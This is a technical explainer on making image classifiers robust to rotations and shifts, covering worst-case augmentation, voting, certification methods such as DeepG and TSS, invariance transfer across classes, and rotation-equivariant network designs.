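The ImageNet score is lower than the 31.4% without the canvas, although the canvas preserves the whole photograph. This is possibly because the canvas makes the photograph's outline visible, and the outline is always upright in training but tilted in the test. For shifts alone on CIFAR-10, the canvas raised worst-case accuracy from 66.2% to 83.4%, so lost content probably does matter there. A test with mirrored borders, which have no black edge, still reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 5.4%.

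### Training on the worst of ten

The obvious remedy is to train on rotated and shifted images. The first three columns below give accuracy under the full grid, and the last gives accuracy on unchanged ImageNet photographs, all in per cent:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 | 76.0 |
| Random transformations from the test range | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 | 66.0 |
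| Random transformations from a wider range | 97.0 | 61.7 | 33.9 | 66.2 |
| Worst of ten from the test range | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 | 76.1 |
| The same, with voting | 97.0 | 77.3 | 56.5 | 74.9 |

Random augmentation largely fixed the failure on MNIST and recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs by 10 points. Widening the augmentation range to rotations of 40 degrees and shifts of about 13% of the image size hardly helped.

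This training covered all the angles in the test. On randomly rotated ImageNet photographs, the augmented network averaged 69.3%, slightly more than the standard network's 67.9%, but it classified only 47.3% of photographs correctly at all 31 angles, compared with 45.0% for the standard network. On CIFAR-10 the average was 91.1% and the worst case 76.3%. Unseen angles are therefore only part of the problem, because a network can do well on average across the angles it was trained on and still misclassify many images at one or more of them.

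Random augmentation does little to improve worst-case accuracy because, once a network handles most transformations of an image, a random draw seldom lands on one that still fails. Engstrom and colleagues therefore drew ten random transformations of each training image, ran the network on all ten and trained it on the one with the highest loss. A failure that affects 5% of transformations turns up in 5% of single draws but in 40% of sets of ten. The method made training take about six times as long. On ImageNet, it raised worst-case accuracy to 52.8% without lowering accuracy on unchanged photographs.

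ManiFool's developers also fine-tuned networks on the harmful transformations it found, which made the networks more invariant. Engstrom and colleagues judged this less effective than their own training and attributed the difference to the limits of gradient search.

The benefit of augmentation also depended on the padding. A CIFAR-10 network trained on random transformations with black borders had a worst-case accuracy of 59.9% when the test borders were black, but 40.6% when they were mirrored. Alternating between the two during training gave 57.0% with black borders and 52.6% with mirrored ones. Part of the benefit evidently comes from learning to handle the kind of border used in training.

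Training networks to resist small pixel changes did not make them robust to rotations and shifts. On MNIST, it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. In the GeoRobust comparison, an Inception V3 network trained this way was not significantly more robust than the ordinary version.

### Voting over transformed copies

Voting changes only how the network is used. It classifies several copies of the test image, each randomly turned by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, and returns the most common prediction. This method suits scattered failures, because the network may still be right at most of the angles near one where it fails.

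On ImageNet, voting raised the worst-case accuracy of the network trained on the worst of ten draws from 52.8% to about 56%. With voting, the networks trained using ten draws from the wider range reached 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on MNIST.

Voting over the copies helps only if the network can already classify slightly rotated images. It lowered the standard MNIST network's worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%, and the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unchanged photographs from 92.6% to 80.4%.

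Random augmentation had lowered accuracy on unchanged ImageNet photographs by 10 points. Voting restored more than half of that loss, raising accuracy from 66.0 to 72.4%. The augmented network had trained almost entirely on tilted and shifted photographs, so it may have done worse on untouched ones because they were unfamiliar. Voting replaced them with copies more like those it had trained on.

### Proofs for a continuous range of angles

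Grid search can miss failures between the angles it tests. Certification is an attempt to prove that the prediction stays correct at every angle in a continuous range. The share of images with such a proof is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, whereas the accuracy measured by a search is an upper limit.

Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), introduced a system called DeepG that works in three steps:

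1. Divide the range of angles into short intervals, for example of one degree.
2. As the image turns through an interval, the brightness of each pixel follows a curve. Find one straight line that stays below this curve and another that stays above it.
3. Calculate bounds on the network's outputs for all images whose pixels lie between their lines. If the correct class must always have the highest score, the proof succeeds for that interval.

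The second step is the difficult one, because a line that fits a few sampled angles may cross the curve elsewhere. In the paper's own example, a pixel's brightness ranges from 0 to 1 and the angle φ runs from 0 to 45 degrees, or about 0.79 radians:

```
φ in radians          0.1    0.2    0.4    0.5    0.7
brightness            0.98   0.97   0.92   0.79   0.44
line 1.07 − 0.9 φ     0.98   0.89   0.71   0.62   0.44
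```

The line stays at or below all five samples, but at φ = 0 it gives 1.07, which is more than the maximum brightness. DeepG calculates how fast the brightness can change between samples to bound the line's error at 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.9 φ, makes it valid at every angle in the interval.

The space between the lines also contains many images that are not rotations of the original, so a proof can fail even though the network is correct at every angle. One test used a small CIFAR-10 network and rotations of up to 10 degrees. Among photographs that the network classified correctly without rotation, 100 random rotations exposed a failure in 10.8%, and DeepG proved that none was possible within that range in 87.8%, leaving only 1.4% undecided. Of all the photographs, including those the network misclassified without rotation, DeepG certified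 about 62.5%.

That network had only four layers, and its training included both rotated images and small pixel attacks. For shifts of up to 2 pixels on MNIST, DeepG certified 77% of correctly classified digits with this kind of combined training, compared with 12% with standard training.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaced DeepG's slow iterative calculations with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, this cut the time per image from 211 seconds to 0.4. The new version, Super-DeepG, certified 98 of 100 digits, which was every digit the network classified correctly without rotation. It certified only 86 when the rotation range was split into intervals of 6 degrees instead of 1.

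Photographs remain harder to certify. Super-DeepG certified 65% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with 74% classified correctly before rotation. For size changes of up to 1%, it certified 75%, compared with 79% classified correctly before resizing. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small photographs, it certified 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

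Full-size ImageNet photographs need a less direct method. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, first build a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to the image many times and predicts the class with the highest average probability. If that class wins clearly, no change to the pixels smaller than a radius R can alter the prediction:

```
R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.1:    R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64
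```

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning class, p₂ is an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R is a distance between images, calculated as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The method then tests many angles and calculates how far the image at any angle in between can be from the nearest tested image. If this distance is always less than R, the proof covers the whole range. Because the probabilities are estimated from random samples, each certificate has a 0.1% risk of error.

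On 500 ImageNet photographs, TSS certified 30.4% for rotations of up to 30 degrees and 26.4% for size changes of up to 30%. However, the noise lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs to 46.2% for the rotation network and 50.8% for the size network, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary one. When Li and colleagues attacked the networks with random and gradient searches over size, the ordinary network kept 49.8% accuracy and the smoothed one 36.4%. The ordinary network may well have been more robust, but it had no guarantee, and the searches may have missed some of its failures.

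The rotation test also used images blackened outside the largest centred circle, so the corners stayed black at every angle. It did not include shifts, so its 30.4% is not comparable with the 31.4% from the grid search.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, have since extended certification with straight-line bounds to the perspective distortion that a moving camera produces on flat objects, such as traffic signs and runways. All these proofs still cover only transformations specified in advance, as Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*. A certificate for rotations of up to 30 degrees does not cover a rotation of 31 degrees, or one of 10 degrees if the photograph is also blurred.

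## Hiding one orientation of one class during training

Random augmentation gives every class the same range of rotations, but ordinary training sets may show some kinds of object at many angles and others at only a few. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) tested whether what a network learns about rotation from some classes transfers to others. For example, if a network trains on nine digits at every angle and on the tenth at every angle except upright, does it recognise the tenth digit upright?

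### Nine complete digits and one incomplete one

Perin and Deny made N copies of each MNIST digit, rotated in steps of 360/N degrees (45 degrees when N = 8). They then chose one class, say the 5s, and set aside all its upright images as the "out-test" set. They trained on a random 90% of the remaining images and used the other 10% as the "in-test" set, to measure ordinary generalisation. They repeated this with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class.

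The task is easier because the training set includes most of the rotated 5s, so the network has usually trained on the same handwritten 5 at other angles. But no upright training image has the label 5, so a network could learn that upright images belong to the other classes. The 6s and 9s are a special problem because the training set contains upside-down 9s, which look like upright 6s but have the label 9.

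The experiment compared three small networks:

- a fully connected network with hidden layers of 512 and 128 units
- a convolutional network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones
- a vision transformer with patches of 4 by 4 pixels

At 8 angles, all three did about as well on the in-test set as on the training set, but considerably worse on the out-test set. Training normally lasted 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Some networks show "grokking", a sudden improvement on test data long after they have fitted the training data, so training was also extended beyond 1,000 epochs, but this did not help.

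Accuracy on the hidden orientation rose gradually as N increased, and with enough angles the networks succeeded. This agrees with the results on digits at six fixed angles, where withholding an angle just 15 degrees from its neighbours lowered accuracy only slightly. A network that had learned that rotating a digit does not, in general, change its label should not need such close neighbours.

### Wide networks as tables of similarities

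To explain the result, Perin and Deny use the neural tangent kernel, a theory of networks with infinitely wide layers. In this limit, with suitably scaled weights, each weight barely moves from its random starting value during training. If the training loss is the squared error, the network then makes the same predictions as kernel regression, a simpler method. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that gives the similarity of two images, and the prediction for a new image x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images:

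```
prediction(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)        summed over all training images xᵢ
```

Fitting means choosing the weights αᵢ so that the formula returns the correct label for every training image. The architecture determines the kernel, and the training images cannot change it.

For images scaled to the same length, the kernel of a fully connected network depends only on their dot product, the sum of the products of corresponding pixels. Turning both images by the same angle leaves this sum unchanged, apart from interpolation effects. A 5 at 45 degrees is therefore as similar to the same 5 at 90 degrees as the upright 5 is to the 5 at 45. With four angles, the similarities might be:

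```
         0°     90°    180°   270°
0°       1      0.4    0.1    0.4
90°      0.4    1      0.4    0.1
180°     0.1    0.4    1      0.4
270°     0.4    0.1    0.4    1
```

The matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front.

The theory starts with two handwritten digits from different classes, labelled +1 and −1, each shown at N angles. The list of images alternates between the digits. The matrix for all 2N images is exactly circulant only if the two digits' images are evenly spaced and each lies midway between its neighbours from the other class. Real handwriting does not meet this condition, so Perin and Deny replace the entries along each diagonal with their average. They acknowledge that nothing justifies this step in advance, and rely on experiments to show that it works.

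### The error on the missing image

A Fourier transform splits a circulant matrix into waves that run round the circle of images. Each frequency has an eigenvalue λ, which is large if the kernel can easily fit labels that vary at that frequency. In the alternating list, the labels +1, −1, +1, −1 form the fastest possible wave, with frequency N. If one image is missing from training, kernel regression makes the following error on it:

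```
ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩

prediction = correct label × (1 − ε)
```

Here ⟨λ⁻¹⟩ is the average of 1/λ over all 2N frequencies. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction. If the error is below 1, the prediction still has the correct sign, and if it is above 1, the method predicts the wrong class.

Perin and Deny first apply the formula to points in space. The N points of one class lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. The other class lies on a parallel circle at distance Δ, turned so that its points fall midway between those of the first. Take Δ = 1, two points per class, and a Gaussian kernel that gives two points at distance d the similarity exp(−d²/2):

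```
to the other point of the same class:    d² = 4,   a = exp(−2)   = 0.135
to each point of the other class:        d² = 3,   b = exp(−1.5) = 0.223

λ₀ = 1 + a + 2b = 1.582       1/λ₀ = 0.632
λ₁ = 1 − a      = 0.865       1/λ₁ = 1.157
λ₂ = 1 + a − 2b = 0.689       1/λ₂ = 1.451
λ₃ = λ₁         = 0.865       1/λ₃ = 1.157

average of the inverses = 1.099
ε = 1.451 / 1.099 = 1.32
```

The prediction is −0.32 times the correct label, so the missing point goes to the wrong class. Repeating the calculation for other distances and numbers of angles gives these errors:

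| Distance Δ between the classes | 2 angles | 4 angles | 8 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 5.02 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

When both classes lie on the same circle, the nearest neighbours of the missing point belong to the wrong class. Adding angles brings these neighbours closer and makes the error worse. Once the classes are far enough apart, adding angles helps, because the missing point's own class has more influence on the prediction. The prediction therefore succeeds only when the classes are well separated and the angles are closely spaced. In the formula, separation increases λ_N, which shrinks the numerator. Closer spacing adds frequencies with tiny eigenvalues, whose large inverses increase the denominator.

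The other class keeps its label at every orientation, but the calculation does not use this as evidence that rotation preserves labels in general. That class only contributes labelled neighbours, some of which shift the prediction towards the wrong label.

### From points to digits

For pairs of real digits at 8 angles, the formula closely tracked the error of exact kernel regression. It also agreed qualitatively with the errors of a normally trained, fully connected network of ordinary width. As before, the eigenvalue λ_N grew with the distance between the average images of the two digits, and the average inverse eigenvalue was larger when the rotated copies of a digit lay closer to their own average. Copies can lie close together even when the angles between them are large, since a nearly round 0 hardly changes when it turns.

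Perin and Deny extended the formula to all ten classes, with several examples of each, by averaging its predictions over pairs of digits. They counted a digit as correctly classified if the formula favoured its true class over each of the others. With 13 handwritten examples per class, the predicted accuracy rose with the number of angles much as a trained network's did. In a related test with two classes, the averaged formula no longer predicted the size of the error correctly, but it still indicated which datasets were harder.

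### Why convolution helps only with shifts

The theory also covers convolutional networks, and for these the last layer matters. Perin and Deny analysed networks with one convolutional layer, followed either by a fully connected layer or by global average pooling. They hid one position of a digit that moved sideways with wrap-around, or one orientation of a digit that turned:

| Last stage | Hidden position | Hidden orientation |
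|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | no guarantee, and poor results | no guarantee, and results much like those without convolution |
| Global average pooling | error of exactly 0 | low error, but not 0 |

Global average pooling produces the same features for every shifted copy of a digit, so the kernel treats all the copies as one image. Some eigenvalues are then exactly zero. Their inverses are infinite, which makes the denominator infinite and the error zero.

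Rotating an image by a quarter turn acts like rotating the filters by a quarter turn in the opposite direction. In an untrained layer the filters are random, and every quarter turn of a filter is as likely as the filter itself. Applying the same quarter turn to two images therefore leaves their similarity unchanged, which makes the matrix circulant. But an image and its rotated copy still produce different features, so the kernel does not treat them as the same image.

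An infinitely wide layer contains close copies of its filters at every quarter turn, so it meets the condition Cohen and Welling described for an equivariant stack of feature maps. This does not make the network invariant, because the last layer can weight the copies differently.

The low error with global average pooling is a partial exception to the general failure, and Perin and Deny cannot fully explain it. They suspect that rotated copies of a digit share local structure, such as short pieces of stroke, which pooling collects regardless of position. When the filters did not overlap, the network misclassified some pairs. The formula was also less accurate for this design, probably because averaging the diagonals distorted its kernel too much.

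### What a fixed kernel leaves out

The theory describes infinitely wide networks, which cannot adapt to a symmetry in the data because their kernel stays fixed during training. The kernel of an ordinary network changes, especially in the first few epochs. Perin and Deny found that the theory still matched their trained networks well, but those networks were small and classified only small images of digits. Perin and Deny do not rule out a different result with deeper networks, other starting weights or photographs such as those in ImageNet.

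Kernels that change with the data can learn a symmetry, at least in arithmetic. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, trained such kernels to add two numbers modulo 61, as on a clock with 61 hours. The sum stays the same if the numbers swap places, or if one rises and the other falls by the same amount. After training on a random half of the 3,721 possible pairs, the kernels got all the others right.

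The choice of missing examples mattered more than their number. When Tomàs and colleagues withheld only the 61 pairs of equal numbers, such as (7, 7), accuracy on those pairs was 0%. Removing one more pair at random from the training set raised test accuracy to 98% with a Gaussian kernel. Their explanation is that in the first case the training set also contained the swapped partner of every pair. The kernel learned only the swap, which maps (7, 7) to itself and so links it to no training example. Removing one more pair broke this pattern by leaving its partner unmatched.

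In the arithmetic task, a symmetry connects any two pairs of numbers with the same sum, but no rotation turns one person's handwritten 5 into another person's. The arithmetic results therefore show that learning features can overcome the limits of a fixed kernel, but they don't show that an image classifier will do so.

### Classes with only a few examples

Hiding exactly one orientation is an artificial test. More often, some classes have thousands of training images and others only a handful. For *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) built such a dataset from Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. The largest class kept 4,828 images and the smallest only 5. Class size was inversely proportional to the square of the class's rank by size, so the second class had about 1,200 images and the tenth about 48.

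They rotated each image once, by a random angle between 0° and 360°. Rotation was therefore equally common in every class, but a class with 5 images had examples at no more than 5 angles. They made 30 versions of the dataset, choosing at random which classes were large and which were small, and trained a ResNet on each. They measured invariance by the KL error on the predicted probabilities, averaged separately for each class.

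The networks were much less invariant to rotation on classes with few training examples than on classes with many. The same pattern appeared when the characters varied in background brightness or stroke thickness instead. A simpler convolutional network also showed it.

Small classes have less varied handwriting than large ones, as well as fewer angles. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues gave every class five original characters and enlarged some classes only by adding more transformed copies of those five. Invariance still increased with class size, so much of the effect comes from the number of transformations in each class's training images.

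Showing the small classes more often made the networks more invariant, but a large gap between classes remained. The method, delayed resampling, first trains the network on the data as they are, then draws images from all classes equally often. For a class with only five images, this repeats the same images without adding new angles.

### When invariance does spread

Other experiments found more transfer. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell apart 50 computer models of objects, such as 50 aeroplanes. The networks saw between 10 and 40 of the objects in all orientations and the rest in only a limited range. The training set always contained 200,000 images.

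As the number of fully seen objects rose, the networks became better at recognising the others in new orientations. The improvement came mainly from orientations that look like in-plane rotations of a familiar view. Accuracy on these was well above the 2% expected from guessing, but on most other new orientations it was at or below chance. Some learning transferred even when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the others were abstract figures made of blocks.

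The kernel account in its pairwise form does not predict this. Under that account, each additional fully seen object competes with the partly seen ones in the orientations they lack, which should make errors more likely. Cooper and colleagues propose that units late in the network detect features that several objects share, such as a wing or a tail. If a unit learns to respond to a wing at many angles because some aeroplanes appear at many angles, it will also respond at those angles to the wing of an aeroplane shown at only a few during training. The invariance of individual units for fully seen objects rose and fell with their invariance for partly seen ones. This correlation supports the proposal but does not prove that the shared units cause the transfer.

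*Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) reports that convolutional networks trained on transformed objects became invariant to rotation and scale for new objects from new classes. Training on as few as 50 objects in 10 classes was enough, and the effect extended from synthetic objects to photographs.

These findings are not as contradictory as they look. MNIST offers only nine complete classes, and a 5 shares few distinctive parts with a 0 or a 1, whereas one aeroplane has most of its parts in common with another. The training sets may also reward different solutions. If every training object appears at every angle, orientation gives no clue to the class, and a network can safely ignore it. In the digit experiment, an upright orientation rules out the incomplete class throughout training, so ignoring orientation means giving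 up a valid clue. (Whether a network trained on rotated copies of every class stays invariant on quite different kinds of images is a separate question.)

### Generating the missing variety

Zhou and colleagues proposed generative invariance transfer, a method that explicitly transfers variation between classes. It first trains a second network to produce new versions of an image, for example with different lighting or a different background. This generator never receives class labels, which encourages it to learn changes that apply to every class. The classifier then trains on generated variants of images from the small classes, with their original labels.

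The table shows mean accuracy over classes, in per cent, on datasets with very uneven class sizes. Both versions use delayed resampling:

| Dataset | Without generated variants | With generated variants |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese characters, varied background | 42.2 | 50.0 |
| Japanese characters, varied stroke thickness | 39.5 | 49.2 |
| German traffic signs | 64.5 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
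| CIFAR-100 | 41.0 | 42.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 17.0 | 17.4 |

The generated variants also made invariance more even across classes on the characters. The gain was largest for traffic signs, which vary a great deal in lighting and background. The method did not help on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of more than 8,000 species, perhaps because the generator could not vary the images without losing the details that distinguish species. Imperfect generated images also reduced accuracy on large classes, which already had enough variety, so the method normally does not augment those classes. On the two CIFAR datasets, a standard set of hand-designed augmentations outperformed the generator when both used the ordinary training loss.

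Zhou and colleagues did not apply the generator to rotation, because they knew of no model of this type that had learned to rotate images. Rotation hardly needs a learned generator, since a few lines of code can turn the images of a small class to any angle. A learned generator is more useful for changes that nobody can write as a formula, such as different weather behind a traffic sign.

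## Rotation symmetry built into the network against rotation learned from augmented data

Augmentation teaches a classifier to tolerate rotation by training it on images rotated to many angles, and it works with any network. Alternatively, the layers can be designed so that rotating the input image always produces correspondingly rotated features. This restricts the architecture and usually takes more computation, but the symmetry does not depend on training.

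### Four orientations of every filter

Group convolution, which Cohen and Welling introduced in 2016, applies each learned filter in all four quarter-turn orientations. The four copies share one set of weights, so training adjusts them together. Take the vertical-edge filter from the beginning, which gives 3 on a patch with a bright right-hand column. Its four orientations respond to brightness on the right, at the top, on the left and at the bottom:

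```
bright side the filter detects     right   top   left   bottom
original patch (right column)        3      0     -3      0
after a quarter turn (top row)       0      3      0     -3
after a half turn (left column)     -3      0      3      0
```

The first filter alone no longer responds to the edge after a quarter turn. With all four filters, the turn shifts the same values one place along. Over a whole image, each of the four feature maps also rotates with the image. After the nonlinear step replaces negative values with zero, the maximum over the four orientations is 3 in every row.

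The network takes that maximum over orientations only near the end, because taking it earlier would discard the direction of the edge, which later layers need. The filters in those layers have four planes of weights, one for each orientation of the incoming features. Such a filter can combine an edge that is bright on the right with a nearby edge that is bright at the top, which together form the upper right corner of a dark shape. To detect the same corner after a quarter turn, the layer rotates each plane and moves it to the next orientation.

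The proof has the same form as the one for shifts. Let g, h and u each stand for a shift combined with a quarter turn, and let f(h) be the feature value at that position and orientation:

```
[f ⋆ w](g) = Σ f(h) w(g⁻¹h)        summed over all positions and orientations h

Σ f(u⁻¹h) w(g⁻¹h) = Σ f(h) w(g⁻¹uh)
                  = Σ f(h) w((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h)
                  = [f ⋆ w](u⁻¹g)
```

Transforming the input by u therefore transforms the output by u and changes nothing else. The nonlinear step and skip connections preserve this property. Added constants and normalisation also preserve it if all four orientations of a filter share the same values.

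How much extra computation built-in rotation symmetry needs depends on the ordinary layer it is compared with. A layer with K filters in four orientations takes in 4K maps from the layer before and outputs 4K maps. It does as much arithmetic as an ordinary layer with 4K filters but has a quarter of the weights. An ordinary layer with the same number of weights would have 2K filters and do a quarter of the arithmetic. Cohen and Welling call the overhead negligible, which is fair for an equal number of maps but not for an equal number of weights.

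"Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks" (Cohen and Welling, 2016) reports error rates of 2.28% on rotated MNIST and 6.46% on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, both the best results at the time. Neither test included rotation angles that were absent from the training data.

### Between quarter turns

A 3 by 3 filter has no exact copy at 45 degrees, because the turned weights fall between the grid positions. Steerable filters avoid this problem by building each filter from fixed patterns that can be turned by a formula. In the simplest case, A measures how brightness changes from left to right and B how it changes from bottom to top:

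```
filter at angle θ  =  cos θ · A + sin θ · B
filter at 45°      =  0.71 A + 0.71 B
```

More elaborate filters add patterns that repeat several times around a circle. Turning one of these patterns only shifts its phase.

Steering rotates the filters exactly to any angle, at least before they are sampled on a grid, but rotating the image still requires interpolation. A network with eight filter orientations also can't match a 20-degree turn exactly, because that angle lies between two of them.

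Subsampling can break even the quarter-turn symmetry, as Edixhoven (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, shows with a numbered 5 by 5 grid. A max-pooling layer takes the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, starting at the top left:

```
 0  1  2  3  4
 5  6  7  8  9         pooled:     6   8
10 11 12 13 14                    16  18
15 16 17 18 19
20 21 22 23 24

pooled, then turned clockwise      turned clockwise, then pooled
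16   6                             21  11
18   8                             23  13
```

The two results have no values in common. Pooling skips the bottom row and the right-hand column before the turn, but afterwards it skips the original top row instead of the original bottom row.

Edixhoven proves that a layer avoids this problem if its input width (including padding) minus its filter width is divisible by the stride. Pooling in 2 by 2 blocks therefore needs an even width. A digit image 28 pixels wide can be pooled twice, to 14 and then 7 pixels, but a third pooling layer would break the symmetry. For 3 by 3 filters with stride 2 and one pixel of padding on each side, the width has to be odd. The first such layer breaks the symmetry for an image 32 pixels wide, but an image 33 pixels wide can shrink to 17, 9 and then 5 pixels with the symmetry preserved.

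Networks that broke this rule became less equivariant during training and generalised significantly worse to unseen orientations. But on common benchmarks, they matched or outperformed exactly equivariant networks when the training data did not have the network's symmetry, because the imperfect constraint let them use orientation where it helped.

### Correct answers from separate features

A network trained on augmented data can classify a digit correctly in all four orientations and still process each one differently. In the digit experiment by Moskalev and colleagues, such a network had a large logit error but was nearly as accurate as the network that shared weights across orientations, as in group convolution.

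Logit error alone can mislead, because doubling all the logits would quadruple it without changing any predicted class. For a second measure that avoids this problem, Moskalev and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced each decision, rotated the maps back to a common orientation and calculated their similarity, where 1 means identical directions. The score was 1.00 for the tied network and 0.17 for the augmented one. In the augmented network's second-to-last layer, representations of the same digit at different orientations could also be far apart while remaining within the region of their class. The network had apparently learned separate features for each orientation. The ordinary training loss does not penalize this, since it rewards only correct labels.

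Such invariance may not extend to images unlike those in training. To test this, the researchers gradually blended the digits with Fashion-MNIST clothing images. The augmented network's invariance error rose rapidly even when the images contained only a little clothing, while the tied network's stayed low. The tied network also kept a larger share of its original accuracy.

For the network trained with a penalty on logit error, the pixel maps reached a similarity of 0.95, and the invariance error stayed low on the blended images. The penalty lowered accuracy by 6 points for rotations and by 3 points in a parallel experiment with three horizontal shifts.

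A linear network suggests why. Suppose an image has two pixels, the transformation swaps them, and the output is 3 times the first pixel plus the second. For the image (1, 0), the swap changes the output from 3 to 1. Gradient descent on the penalty alone moves the weights from (3, 1) to (2, 2), which removes the difference. More generally, Moskalev and colleagues prove that in a linear network the penalty never increases the largest output change that a small input change can cause. Their trained nonlinear networks also became considerably less sensitive to input changes of any kind. Some of that lost sensitivity had probably helped the networks tell digits apart.

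### Features compared with those of an untrained network

A milder picture of augmentation comes from Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*. For each image, they record the features at every orientation and calculate how far these lie from their own average:

```
              mean distance of the turned copies' features from their average
error   =     ---------------------------------------------------------------
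              mean distance between the features of different images
```

A fully invariant network scores 0. Without the denominator, shrinking all of a network's features would improve its score, even if larger weights in the last layer kept its predictions unchanged.

One experiment compared ten ordinary convolutional networks with ten that had eight orientations built in through steerable filters. All twenty were trained on randomly rotated digits, excluding the 9s, with a circular mask hiding the corners of the images. Every network exceeded 98% accuracy.

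The built-in networks were more invariant in both their final features and their predicted probabilities, and the difference was much larger in the earlier layers. Training hardly made the ordinary networks' layers more equivariant, so their invariance seems to arise mainly near the end of the network. Kvinge and colleagues also searched several versions of AlexNet for filters that were rotated copies of one another. The version with built-in symmetry contained exact copies by design, but augmentation did not produce them in the others. The search was preliminary, but it suggests that augmented networks do not usually learn group convolution.

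The group tested whether the learned invariance carried over to noisy, blurred and inverted digits, handwritten characters from other alphabets, and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. On these images, the augmented networks' features were slightly less invariant than those of networks with built-in symmetry, but far more invariant than those of untrained networks. Augmentation had therefore taught the networks something about rotation that was not specific to the training digits.

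The ranking was different for predicted probabilities. Untrained networks were the most invariant, probably because their output barely depends on the input, followed by the networks with built-in symmetry and then the augmented ones. Low error on very unfamiliar images can therefore be a sign of insensitivity. The results also depend on the choice of distance. When Kvinge and colleagues compared only the directions of the feature vectors, the ordinary networks scored better than those with built-in symmetry, apparently because they spread different images further apart, which increases the denominator.

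The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Moskalev and colleagues compared outputs with those of a network whose invariance error is exactly zero, so any loss of invariance looked serious. Kvinge and colleagues compared features, using untrained networks as the reference, and reached a milder conclusion. Both studies found that the predicted probabilities of networks trained on augmented data were less invariant on unfamiliar images than those of networks with built-in symmetry. The architectures also differed, since Moskalev and colleagues used no convolution. Kvinge and colleagues consider built-in symmetry the safer choice where invariance is critical and unfamiliar data are likely.

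A much larger survey supports both findings. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) examined 410 image classifiers and found that larger models, more data and modern training methods reduced equivariance error more than blurring before subsampling did. But the models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap grew on images from other distributions.

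### A filter grid that turns and stretches with the image

Combining rotation and size makes group convolution expensive. Eight orientations at six sizes already require 48 versions of each filter. Sun and Blu (2023), in *Empowering Networks with Scale and Rotation Equivariance Using a Similarity Convolution*, keep a single version and adjust the positions at which it samples the image:

```
ordinary convolution       Σ f(x + t) w(t)
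similarity convolution     Σ f(x + M(x) t) w(t)       summed over the filter positions t
```

The matrix M(x) rotates and scales the sampling grid to match the local orientation and size at x. The network estimates both by finding the angle and scale at which a fixed pattern best matches the surroundings of x. The pattern is a sum of waves in the angle and the logarithm of the radius, so the network can calculate the match at any angle and scale from a few filter responses.

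If the image turns by 40 degrees, so does the estimated orientation at the corresponding point. The grid turns by the same angle, so the filter receives the same values as before. In the edge example, a correct estimate would keep the response at 3 after any turn. Pooling over all positions then gives an output that does not change when the image rotates. Unlike a scale-channel network, this design does not have to process several resized copies of the image.

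Sun and Blu trained versions of ResNet-18 on ordinary MNIST digits and tested them on digits turned by any angle, enlarged by up to a factor of two, or both turned and enlarged as well as shifted. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network | Unchanged | Turned | Enlarged | Turned, enlarged and shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 99.5 | 44.4 | 73.2 | 33.6 |
| Adjusts to rotation only | 99.2 | 97.2 | 72.9 | 70.7 |
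| Adjusts to size only | 99.3 | 35.2 | 99.2 | 39.2 |
| Adjusts to both | 99.1 | 96.9 | 98.5 | 92.3 |
| Adjusts to both, light augmentation | 99.4 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 95.1 |

Each adjustment corrects only the kind of change it targets. The light augmentation covered only rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and sizes from 0.8 to 1.2, but it helped on the full test range. It may have made the network more tolerant of small interpolation errors.

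Sun and Blu also plotted accuracy against rotation angle and size, turning or resizing the whole test set by the same amount at each point. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped steeply at angles well outside its training range, while the similarity network's stayed high at all angles. The similarity network's accuracy was also fairly flat over a wide range of sizes, but it fell at the extremes, where the filters no longer cover enough of the digit and the samples lie too far apart.

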